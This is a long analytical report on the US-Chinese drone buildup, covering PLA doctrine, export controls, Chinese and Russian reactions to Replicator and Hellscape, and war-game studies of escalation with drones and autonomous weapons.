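Defense One (2024) reported that the PLA was seeking cheap, expendable drones for saturation attacks. By February 2026, the PLA had made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements, according to Asia Society (2026), and recent coverage showed several one-way drones flying in low together to overload defenses. These sources show what the PLA is practicing but not how many such drones it owns.

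### A poor fit for a cheap war?

ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (April 2026) argues that the PLA may be preparing for the wrong kind of drone war. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the PLA had invested in AI swarms and in large, sophisticated aircraft meant to survive their missions. ISW thinks the PLA now interprets the war in ways that support those choices, although simple, expendable drones have dominated the fighting.

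ISW gives two examples from *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper. One commentary praised the battlefield successes of Rubikon, Russia's center for drone warfare, but left out the cheap drones it uses. The other article recognized that jamming limits drones in Ukraine, then concluded that AI swarms would solve the problem. ISW believes fear makes these habits harder to correct. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has purged more than 100 senior military officials since 2022, so an officer who questions an official priority takes a serious personal risk.

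ISW acknowledges that it did not review everything the PLA has written about drones and that the Chinese approach may turn out to be better. Its sources, which include newspapers and state television, are also more likely to cover impressive machines than mass-produced quadcopters.

China has reportedly converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones with automatic flight controls. ISW presents them as a sign that the PLA still emphasizes swarms, but they are closer to the cheap, expendable weapons that ISW says the PLA undervalues. A J-6 could cross the Taiwan Strait in about ten minutes, and Taiwan might have to use an expensive missile to stop it.

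The mismatch also depends on where the PLA expects to fight. Short-range FPV drones would be of little use in the opening days of a war over Taiwan, unless launched from ships near the coast. ISW thinks China would use swarms to exhaust air defenses and clear the way for missiles, much as Russia uses its larger drones over Ukrainian cities. FPV drones would be more useful once troops were ashore. If the PLA had too few by then, Chinese factories could make up the shortage faster than any other country's, provided the new drones could reach the island.

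Factories would help less with the PLA's habits of command. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily* consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. ISW sensibly suggests that training FPV pilots on a large scale and adding FPV companies to ordinary army brigades would be signs of a real change.

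### Export controls and bans

Washington began removing Chinese parts from its military drones before the current race. The defense law for fiscal 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software. One likely reason is that a manufacturer that controls a drone's software may be able to find its pilot, as with AeroScope, or change how the drone behaves after selling it.

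The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, and DJI sued two years later, according to Fan (2026), in *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist*. The listing stops the Pentagon from contracting with DJI, and from 2027 a broader ban will cover purchases through third parties. In August 2026, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case. The appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for believing that DJI contributes to China's defense industry, as quoted by Godoy and Freifeld (2026) in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. The Pentagon may have good classified reasons for the listing, but outsiders can't assess them.

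The restrictions may soon affect American consumers more directly. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which authorizes radio equipment for sale, proposed to stop the import and marketing of previously approved drones and parts from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) notes that owners could keep flying the drones they already have. DJI called the proposal a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*.

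China has responded by restricting what it supplies. In late 2024 it withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. On August 5, 2026, it began case-by-case reviews of all U.S.-bound exports of drones, key parts and technology on its control list, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026). The reviews had barely started by the end of that month, so they can explain little of the parts shortage then slowing the Pentagon's FPV deliveries.

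Refusing a license slows a rival's program, which is part of what sabotage is supposed to do under MAIM, but China can do it openly, without an attack, and can reverse it later. However, each refusal gives American companies another reason to find different suppliers, even at several times the price.

China's revised rules for exports of drones and related equipment to all countries took effect on November 18, 2026. The commerce ministry and customs agency issued them jointly with the military's Equipment Development Department, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Under the limits listed in Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026), exporters need a license for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more. Drones that fly for 30 minutes to three hours and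 can handle strong gusts qualify for a simpler procedure. The rules also cover engines above 16 kilowatts and some radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft.

These limits are a rare case of a government publishing its measures of which drones are dangerous. It chose endurance, engine power and the number of aircraft one station can control, none of which depends on how many drones a factory makes. A typical FPV drone flies for less than half an hour, which is below the endurance limits, but the rules may still cover some of its parts.

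The rules could also hurt Russia. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that they cover some of the engines used in the Shahed drones that Russia assembles in Tatarstan. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner thanked China but said that the rules left out some critical parts. The effect on Russia will depend largely on enforcement, since it reportedly gets nearly 90% of the sanctioned technology it needs from or through China.

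### Did Replicator prompt China's buildup?

Many of China's important investments came before the US announced Replicator in August 2023, which suggests that China was not mainly reacting to the American drone program. The dates before 2023 in the table are from ISW, which relies partly on a study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | An applicant linked to the PLA files its earliest known patent application for swarm technology |
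| 2020 | Xi makes intelligentization, the rebuilding of the PLA around AI, a major priority |
| 2021 | The PLA identifies swarms as a field in which it could overtake the United States |
| **August 2023** | **The Pentagon announces Replicator** |
| Summer 2024 | PLA defenses stop only 40% of the drones in an exercise |
| November 2024 | China unveils the Jiutian carrier drone |
| November 2025 | The *Sichuan* begins sea trials |
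| March 2026 | State television shows Atlas, and Reuters reports the J-6 conversions |

Even some of the later entries probably began before Replicator. A warship with a new kind of catapult takes years to design and build, and the Jiutian appeared only 15 months after Hicks's speech. Replicator could have changed how urgently China pursued these projects, but it can't have been why China started most of them.

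China was still paying attention to the United States. Its large fixed-wing drones resemble the American Reaper, and its goal of overtaking the Americans in swarms was openly competitive. China was responding to older American weapons, and Hicks then designed Replicator partly in response to China's growing forces. Each government can truthfully say the other started first, depending on which year it chooses as the starting point.

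If China is responding to Replicator, the response is most likely to appear in its counter-drone weapons, since a state that expects thousands of American drones needs ways to stop them. The 40% result, which The Cipher Brief attributes to a Defense One report, gave the PLA a good reason to improve. Its effort now combines jamming, AI-directed interceptors and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (The Star, November 2026) reported that brigades were still experimenting and that analysts feared they were duplicating one another's work.

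Chinese companies were already exhibiting anti-drone lasers in the late 2010s, and the war in Ukraine alone would have justified a larger effort. Cheung and McReynolds (2025) say in *Autonomous Battlefield* that lessons from that war are reshaping the PLA's planning. Infantry brigades learning to hide from quadcopters are probably responding to Ukraine. Defenses for ports and landing ships against long-range drones and unmanned boats would be better evidence that China is responding to American plans for the Taiwan Strait, though Ukraine's attacks on Russia's Black Sea Fleet also showed the need for such defenses.

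### How Washington reads the factories

American analysts often treat China's civilian drone industry as a preview of the country's military. Hosford, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls data from the industry a "treasure trove" for understanding the Communist Party's plans. Some of the products he found are hard to explain except as military equipment, since few civilians need a coating that absorbs radar at very high temperatures or a 100-kilometre data link. But he admits that exhibitions mix these products with ordinary civilian goods and that the two can be hard to tell apart.

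For ordinary camera drones and crop sprayers, the inference is much weaker. China would have most of this industry even if it had no intention of taking Taiwan, because people around the world want the products. The industry also makes it hard for Beijing to reassure Washington. Beijing could limit the PLA's stockpile of attack drones, but it won't close DJI, so China could still build a new stockpile.

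Washington can prepare for everything China's drone factories might produce, but a plan to buy 200,000 small drones by 2028 looks tiny against that output. Or it can wait for signs that the factories are converting to military production, such as large warhead orders and new schools for FPV pilots, though these may give only a few months' warning. Waiting is less dangerous if the factories are making short-range drones. But a Jiutian, with a range of 7,000 kilometres, could reach American bombers on Guam, and counting DJI's exports would not show how many Jiutians China is building.

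## How Chinese and Russian sources read these programs

Chinese officers, engineers and journalists have followed American drone plans since 2023, much as American analysts follow China's drone factories. Officials have mocked the plans in public, but many specialists take them seriously and have proposed ways to shoot the drones down, jam them or build similar ones. No published source clearly shows anyone in China describing cheap drones as an American bid for AI dominance, though one prominent commentator came close. There is much less evidence on Russia, and the war in Ukraine influences all of it.

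### Who is writing, and for whom

Chinese and Russian sources may give very different impressions of the same American program because they have different aims. A defense ministry spokesman answers reporters' questions and defends government policy, while *PLA Daily* tells soldiers what the leadership considers important. Engineers who publish in a technical journal want to interest other engineers and often need funding for their next project, and television producers have to keep people watching.

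*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, compared academic articles with news coverage. News reports and opinion pieces tend to stay closer to the Communist Party's positions and may leave out weaknesses the Party would find inconvenient. Academic articles can also mislead, because they may not match what military units do.

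The most authoritative Chinese texts are becoming scarce. Morris (2026), drawing on dozens of war games, including some in which he played the Chinese side, warns in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that analysts increasingly infer Chinese strategy from outdated books on doctrine. In February 2025, China's internet regulator restricted who may publish military information online and what they may reveal about weapons tests, exercises and units. Morris finds that recent articles in *PLA Daily* either contain little about how the PLA would use new technology in war or bury it in political jargon. Less capable analysts are then likely to "mirror-image", or assume that Chinese officers think as they do. An American who already believes in a race for AI dominance could easily read one into a vague Chinese editorial.

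Sometimes the outlet alone is a reason for doubt. Cheung and McReynolds relay a claim that the Jiutian carrier drone released 200 small drones in battlefield tests in Syria and kept 95% of the formation intact under heavy jamming. Their source is Baijiahao, a platform on which almost anyone can publish. The claim appeared about four months after China first showed the aircraft. It is hard to believe, and it is not evidence of the PLA's own view of the Jiutian.

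Public writing is therefore better evidence of which problems Chinese officers and engineers are working on than of what Xi Jinping believes about American intentions.

### Hellscape in public and among specialists

*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton 2026), from the China Maritime Studies Institute at the U.S. Naval War College, is the most direct study of the question. It examines how PLA sources have reacted to Hellscape and Replicator. Easton dates the first American use of the term "Hellscape" to August 2023, the month Replicator was announced and almost a year before Paparo's interview made the term famous.

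China's defense ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell" and called them "extremely psychotic". Asia Business Daily's *US-China Generals Exchange 'Hellish Strategy'* names the spokesman as Wu Qian and gives a milder translation, "crazy and inhumane". The PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger", Mao Zedong's term for an enemy that only looks strong, and claimed that it was unable and unwilling to defend Taiwan. The outlet argued that Hellscape would fail, partly because Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived.

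None of this is a military assessment. A spokesman who admitted that Hellscape might work would strengthen American deterrence. The argument about dead defenders also assumes that the Americans would come too late. It doesn't address what their drones could do to an invasion fleet if the drones were already in place.

Easton finds that many Chinese military experts take Hellscape and Replicator seriously. They respect the basic idea of using large numbers of cheap drones and see it as one of the keys to future war. Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, writes in his introduction to Easton's study that senior officials and prominent PLA commentators deride the plans, while people in the defense industry are considerably less dismissive.

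People in the defense industry have their own reasons to be impressed, since an engineer who wants money for Chinese swarms benefits from a convincing American threat. ISW's warning about the PLA's bias toward swarms applies here too. If these specialists are biased, they should exaggerate the danger, so it is telling that they describe a danger to a campaign against Taiwan, not to China's nuclear forces or its survival.

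Some Chinese observers also consider Hellscape a "strategic ploy". In their view, the United States wants to weaken China's determination to use force against Taiwan and to burden it so that it keeps reacting to American moves. This reading is hostile but quite accurate, because Hicks's team chose its words partly to deter the PLA, and deterrence looks like an attack on resolve to those it targets.

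The suspicion that the United States is trying to make China overspend matters for MAIM. If a few thousand cheap drones led China to put an expensive laser on every landing ship, the United States would gain something even if none of the drones ever flew. A government that suspects this should look for cheaper defenses. It has no particular reason to attack its rival's factories or datacenters, since an expensive overreaction is what it thinks the rival wants.

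According to Easton, Chinese experts have proposed countering the drones with lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American logistics. Lasers and jamming would be useful only once drones were approaching. Attacks on logistics are more dangerous in a crisis, because the PLA would do best to hit the ships, aircraft and depots that supply Hellscape before the drones reach the strait. This incentive to strike early adds to the instability caused by rushing drones there in a crisis, even if both sides see them as ordinary weapons.

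According to *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow, 2025), PLA analysts have assumed for decades that American forces would intervene in a war over Taiwan, up to and including strikes on the mainland. Chinese planners therefore expected an American intervention before Hellscape, and a long-range drone that can reach a Chinese port adds to a danger they were already preparing for. They can learn something from it about how the United States would fight, but very little about its intentions.

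Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities find the ideas behind the two programs worrying but are probably not convinced that the programs have succeeded. That view would be reasonable, since only hundreds of Replicator drones had reached American troops by mid-2025. China has so far reacted mostly to plans and slogans, which limits what anyone can infer from its reaction. Its tone might change considerably if 100,000 long-range drones arrived in Japan and the Philippines.

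### Replicator on television and in the press

On August 31, 2023, three days after Hicks announced Replicator, China Central Television (CCTV) broadcast a 25-minute program called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China". A hologram of Hicks stood beside the presenter in a virtual room overlooking the Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman say the program's tone alternated between serious, hyperbolic and propagandistic. Almost exactly a year later, CCTV's military channel spent half an hour on what it called the "conspiracy" of Replicator, with AI-generated graphics, several commentators and a picture of the text of Hicks's original speech.

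The phrases "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy" have a weaker source than the television programs. Hicks and Sherman report them as Chinese reactions to Replicator, but they cite a speech Hicks gave in August 2024 and do not name a Chinese publication. The phrases are consistent with the "paper tiger" line, and Hicks may well have had good translations. But she selected them as an official promoting the program, so they can't show how common the opinion was in China.

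Calling Replicator both a conspiracy and a fantasy is slightly inconsistent, though propagandists often describe an enemy as both sinister and incompetent. Neither word implies that the program would give the United States a decisive lead, and "fantasy" implies that it couldn't.

In a much more sober 2023 article in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, Zhang Yifan argued that Replicator was not really an innovation, because the American military had been moving toward intelligent, swarming drones for years and the war in Ukraine had corrected and accelerated that trend. In Zhang's view, Hicks was using administrative tools to stimulate the defense industry and get drones into service faster. The military reason for the shift, Zhang wrote, is that large ships and aircraft have become hard to hide and protect, and they cost too much to lose.

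Hicks and Sherman published a similar explanation almost three years later, describing Replicator as partly a way to make the Pentagon buy faster. Zhang's came soon after the announcement, drew on a public speech, and appeared in a newspaper known for its nationalism. It shows that an outsider could recognize ordinary military competition in Replicator even while the Pentagon was keeping the details secret, though one article can't show that Chinese leaders agreed.

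Xinhua covered Hegseth's announcement of the Autonomous Warfare Command in a short, factual report, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which contains no criticism. It cites the Wall Street Journal on the Pentagon's attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare, with a request of $74 billion for drones and defenses against them. That total covers more than the $53.6 billion under the Drone Dominance name. The report also says that Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich will lead a study of future warfare. Other Chinese comment on the command has been hard to find.

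Xinhua also left out Hegseth's talk of military dominance "for decades to come". The item was so short that the omission may mean nothing, but the quotation would have been very useful to an editor who wanted to portray the command as a bid for superiority.

### What PLA writers want from AI

If Chinese military writers saw massed drones as a step toward intolerable superiority, they would probably say so in their own work on the subject. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with newspaper articles and statements by senior officers. The main theme was the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. *PLA Daily* alone ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the kill chain.

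Two writers from an air defense brigade proposed a system that works somewhat like a ride-hailing app. Commanders would post a list of targets without choosing the weapon for each one. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the attacks. In the more technical articles, researchers worked on algorithms that keep a swarm in formation, plan its route and divide targets among its members.

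Major General Zeng Haiqing described cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft that would divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defenses. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, expected unmanned systems to eventually match crewed ones in number and then become the "main actors" in war. In January 2026, state television reported that the university was testing swarm software that could let one operator control more than 200 drones. But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of the PLA using AI in the field to speed up decisions or coordinate swarms, and no publicized results.

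The PLA wants much the same thing as Hicks did. This makes its officers less likely to regard cheap drones as illegitimate in themselves, and it would make a public complaint awkward. But China could still fear that the United States will get them first.

Chinese authors also write about their own program in terms that could alarm Washington. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the same university, wrote that AI and related technologies should create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. An American analyst could cite that sentence as evidence of a Chinese bid for superiority, just as a Chinese analyst could cite Hegseth on dominance. Fu and Hegseth were both addressing domestic audiences that wanted to hear ambitious goals.

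Researchers at the university gave the clearest warning about American autonomous weapons. They argued that once "an individual hegemonic country", evidently the United States, had deployed such weapons widely, it would be less deterred from intervening in regional conflicts. They also worried about an arms race. Their argument fits the view that a buildup makes war more likely, and it applies even if the United States does not become unbeatable.

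When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box" and said the decision could pose "immeasurable risks to the world", although the policy change had not put any weapons into service. The PLA's specialists discussed actual drones much more calmly, which suggests that Chinese public statements associate AI as a general technology, but not cheap drones, with catastrophe.

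Wang and colleagues found little discussion of dangers that Western writers regularly raise, including escalation and AI systems that escape human control. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University studied how software could predict a drone's purpose, such as scouting, attacking or acting as a decoy, to avoid wasting defenses on unimportant targets. Misjudging a drone's purpose could matter much more if it were flying toward a missile base, but the PLA's published work rarely considers how such a mistake might lead to escalation.

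Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worry that an enemy might attack the computing centers or power plants that military AI depends on. They treat this as a wartime weakness, so a Chinese officer familiar with this literature could reasonably interpret an attack meant as a MAIM warning as the start of a war.

### Copying and countering

If the security dilemma is driving the buildup, we would expect China to mostly copy American drones and build defenses against them, and there is good evidence that it is doing both.

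A team led by Chen Huize, an engineer in PLA Unit 92116, simulated a blockade of Taiwan using only unmanned systems. According to Asia Business Daily, citing the South China Morning Post, large and medium-sized drones from the mainland would first identify important military and government sites. Drones launched from ships would then find and attack hidden targets, smaller ones would attack radars, and unmanned boats would follow. Chen presented the plan as a cheaper way to fight in the conditions Hellscape would create, with fewer casualties. The team's paper doesn't give the number or types of drones, so it doesn't show whether the plan is feasible.

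In *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, Zhang and Dong (2025) approach the problem as aircraft engineers. They analyze the costs of several cheap American drones, compare three ways of launching a swarm and recommend a Chinese design weighing more than 150 kilograms at takeoff. Its wings would fold so that many drones could be launched in quick succession from boxes. It is much larger than an FPV quadcopter because Zhang and Dong consider long range essential. They treat the American drones as products to learn from and the remaining difficulties as mechanical, such as unfolding the wings and connecting the engine to the propeller outside the box.

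Chinese experts also draw practical lessons from the war in Ukraine. Those quoted by Cheung and McReynolds praise fibre-optic guidance for resisting jamming and recommend combining radar, jammers, lasers and microwave weapons against swarms. Wang Ya'nan, an aerospace expert, complained that traditional defenses often cost hundreds of times as much as the drones they shoot down. Other experts disagreed with one another about whether AI should be central to future forces or remain an aid to people. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) describe China as using the war as a "military laboratory" and trace how the PLA turns its lessons into training, purchases, equipment and changes to its units.

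China also seems to be building the defenses its experts recommend. The U.S. Army War College's *Rethinking Denial* says China is developing lasers, microwave weapons and electronic warfare that could defeat Hellscape. Photographs on social media appeared to show a laser on a Type 071 amphibious transport dock, a ship that could carry troops to Taiwan. The South China Morning Post reported that it was the first Chinese amphibious ship known to have one. Global Times' *Foreign media hype of alleged Chinese laser-armed warship undue* objected in 2025 that China had not officially announced any lasers on its ships.

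The navy presumably put the laser on a landing ship because it expects drones to attack such ships and wants them to survive. The laser need not be a response to Hellscape, since Chinese companies were exhibiting similar weapons years earlier and Taiwan has drones of its own.

### Where Chinese officials see a strategic threat

Chinese officials speak quite differently about weapons in space. In September 2026, U.S. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged that the United States had weapons in orbit. Baptista (2026), in *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged Washington to "uphold global strategic stability", a phrase that in diplomacy usually refers to the nuclear balance.

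The Chinese state newspaper Global Times immediately accused the United States of pursuing "space hegemony", and the military analyst Song Zhongping told the newspaper that other countries "may be forced to respond". A week earlier, the state news agency Xinhua had warned of a "security dilemma" much like the one Jervis described, in which other countries would strengthen their defenses against space weapons and the United States would then treat those defenses as new threats.

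China and Russia use similar language about missile defense when it protects the American homeland. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile shield, deeply destabilizing. They have reason for concern because a shield that could not stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

Chinese observers discuss missile defense more as a campaign problem than a strategic threat when it protects military forces in Asia. According to *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities* (2024), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, they expect better missile defenses and wider dispersal to help American and allied forces survive. That would make a war over Taiwan harder for China to win, but it would not weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

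Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made the remark closest to MAIM. In September 2026, he told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". According to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which relays press reports of the speech, he accused Washington of militarizing AI and putting it into systems from drones to ballistic missiles.

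Gao, who is not a government official, mentioned drones and AI dominance in the same argument. But he listed drones as one of many American uses of AI and did not suggest that they would produce the dominance. The remedies he offered were open-source AI and China's control of rare earths, which could make it harder for Washington to turn advances in AI into weapons. He threatened to compete and to withhold materials, but did not threaten sabotage.

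| American activity | Who reacted | Main objection | Language of strategic threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellscape and Replicator | Defense ministry, PLA media and specialists | Inhumane, unrealistic or a ploy to weaken China's resolve | Little |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Xinhua | None | No |
| Autonomous weapons in general | Researchers at a PLA university | Makes interventions easier and may start an arms race | Some |
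| Weapons in orbit | Foreign ministry and state media | Undermines strategic stability | Yes |
| National missile defense | Chinese and Russian governments | Destabilizing | Yes |
| Bid for AI dominance | Victor Gao | China will not allow it | Yes |

The angriest language in this comparison is about Hellscape, but it is among the least strategic. "Burn in hell" expresses outrage about Taiwan, which Beijing considers its own territory. The milder phrase "strategic stability," used about orbital weapons, implies a danger to the nuclear balance. Judging Chinese alarm by the harshness of the language would misleadingly suggest that drones worry Beijing more than orbital weapons do.

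Self-interest explains some of the difference. China has campaigned for years against weapons in space, so its diplomats already have the language to criticize them. It has much less reason to portray cheap drones as destabilizing, because it has the world's largest drone industry and wants swarms of its own. It may be silent about drones partly because it wants to avoid limits on weapons it expects to be good at making.

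Chinese silence is also only moderate evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that China's leaders privately see American drones as part of a bid for dominance. There might be a 50% chance that an official or military writer would say so publicly if the leaders held that view, and a 10% chance if they didn't. Finding no such statement would lower the estimate from 10% to about 6%. China has published less about military affairs since 2025, so the reduction should be smaller still.

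Chinese engineers' work is stronger evidence of how China views these programs than what its officials leave unsaid. The engineers are designing similar drones and ways to defeat them, which would be an inadequate response if American drones were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless. The evidence so far suggests that China's military professionals treat American drones as a serious problem for a war over Taiwan and as a technology in which they can compete.

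### Russian statements

Russian officials have said less about the purpose of foreign drone programs than about the people behind them. Miroshnik cited Schmidt's ownership of the company that makes the Hornet in complaining about American involvement in attacks on Russia. Schmidt had also helped to write the best-known proposal for deterring a future superintelligence, but there is little public sign that Russian officials have connected that proposal with his drone company.

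The war makes Russian reactions difficult to interpret. Ukraine's drones strike Russia every day, so Russian officials have reason to object to the factories that make them even if they don't see the drones as a bid for AI dominance. A Russian attack on such a factory wouldn't be evidence that they do. Only Russia's reaction to drones that NATO countries were building for their own forces, away from the war, would come close to a fair test of whether it sees such programs that way.

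Russia's description of its program also shows how loosely governments talk about superiority. When Deputy Defense Minister Krivoruchko spoke of "superiority over the enemy", he meant an advantage on a battlefield where both armies have millions of drones. Hendrycks and colleagues mean something far larger when they write about dominance, but an intelligence service searching for this kind of language would find both.

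Russia has responded to Ukraine's AI-guided drones mainly by developing its own. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a notice of a CSIS study, describes how Russia takes whatever AI tools are available, tests them in combat and spreads the ones that work across its forces. This is an American account of Russian behavior, so it can't establish what Moscow believes, but the behavior is consistent with a government that expects to match its enemy's technology.

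Vladimir Putin connected drones with AI dominance long before the present buildup. In September 2017, he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that a monopoly by anyone would be undesirable. He also predicted that future wars would be fought with drones, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. A Russian planner who took both remarks literally could see a rival's drone production as part of a contest for world power.

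Putin was speaking about AI in general, and the war in Ukraine has since contradicted his prediction about surrender. Both armies lose thousands of drones a day and replace them. Russia's official warnings have focused on what drones might hit and how many might cross its borders. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, includes drones, bombers and cruise missiles among the weapons whose mass launch against Russia could lead to a nuclear response.

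## What war games and survey experiments show about escalation

Official statements are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, so researchers also study how officers and other specialists respond to hypothetical ones. In a war game, participants take on roles and decide how to respond to a scenario. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents slightly different versions of the same scenario and compare their answers.

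Nearly all the evidence from war games and survey experiments is about how governments would respond to an incident involving drones. But people often also use these studies to judge what governments would conclude about a rival that builds drones in very large numbers.

### Losing a drone

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg ran seven short games with 28 participants, nearly all from the US armed forces. Each team of three to five acted as a planning cell at an American air operations center. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams, chosen at random, read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to plan a response.

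All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. One joked about sending Katunia a bill and agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several participants on the drone teams feared that ignoring the loss would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft, and one team threatened to retaliate with force next time.

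There were only seven games, but the result was unusually clear. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had favored strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. The games also compared the loss of an uncrewed aircraft with four deaths, so they could not separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having a crew at all.

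In a survey experiment by Lin-Greenberg, 158 US military officers chose among five responses to the loss of an aircraft, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even when the pilot survived.

This is good evidence about how American officers respond to losing a drone, but much weaker evidence about how anyone responds to being attacked by drones. The Predator was an unarmed scout, and Katunia fired the only shot. If a thousand one-way attack drones had hit Katunia's airfields, they might have killed people on the ground, and the lack of pilots would have mattered little to those attacked.

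Mass production should strengthen the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found. One participant called the Predator, which costs about $4 million, "a mostly disposable asset", and a $5,000 drone is far more disposable. Lin-Greenberg expects states to lose patience when repeated losses begin to hamper their operations. A state with hundreds of thousands of drones could ignore shootdowns for much longer than a state with few.

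However, restraint after an incident may encourage more incidents. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) extends the argument to the decision to send forces at all. Schleusener, discussing the book, quotes its warning of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who risk no crews are more willing to begin an operation. MIT News quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that drones have led leaders to use force in more situations, but that these confrontations "are not necessarily escalating".

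The overall risk of war depends on how drones change both the number of clashes and the chance that each one leads to war. If drones tripled the number of clashes but made each one a third as likely to lead to war, the risk would stay about the same. We can't estimate either number from seven games.

### Fighting with autonomous systems on every side

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, is often cited as evidence that autonomous weapons can cause escalation. Its war game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. RAND reported that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation.

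Fukuda's 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institution, describes the game move by move. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in it. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft.

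The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

That part fits Lin-Greenberg's findings well. But the allies killed a submarine crew after losing only machines, which Lin-Greenberg's drone teams would probably have considered excessive. The allies may have responded more harshly because they had already been through a blockade and a sinking, whereas the drone teams were responding to one shootdown. China's players may also have thought it fairly safe to attack unmanned targets, and Fukuda lists this low psychological barrier among the causes of the escalation.

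Fukuda's account gives less evidence that speed caused the escalation. The Americans had time to be puzzled by the blockade, and people decided to sink the submarine. RAND may have seen effects of speed in details that Fukuda left out, but the moves he describes look more like misunderstanding. This was also a single game, with no comparison in which both sides had only crewed forces. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region, so the players might have ended up at war even if they had only had older weapons.

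RAND made a more useful distinction between who makes the decisions and who is in the line of fire. It judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines do most of the fighting, as was mostly true of the American and Japanese forces in the game, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. By that distinction, an FPV drone that a pilot steers until impact carries less risk of escalation, however many a country builds, than an automated system that defends a crewed warship.

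The safer arrangement put the United States and Japan at a military disadvantage, because it left them reacting to China's moves. A government that expects this might give its machines more freedom so that it doesn't fall behind.

Players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomously their weapons operated. During a joint exercise, Japan and the United States switched their ships' missile defenses to fully autonomous operation, but China only watched. The signal may have failed because China was unimpressed, but in a real crisis China might not know about the change at all.

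### An AI accident near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample: 214 national security specialists in 48 teams. Three ChatGPT models, all now long out of date, also played. The human teams played senior American officials in a 2026 crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group. The AI weapon was a network linking the group's ship defenses, not a drone. It could select targets and fire by itself, or wait for a person to approve each shot.

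In the first of the game's two stages, the teams recommended when the ships could fire and how much freedom to give the AI. Some teams read that the AI assessed threats correctly 70 to 85% of the time, others 95 to 99%. The amount of crew training also varied. In the second stage, the president used the system regardless of what the team had advised, and it opened fire on the militia boats, causing many Chinese casualties.

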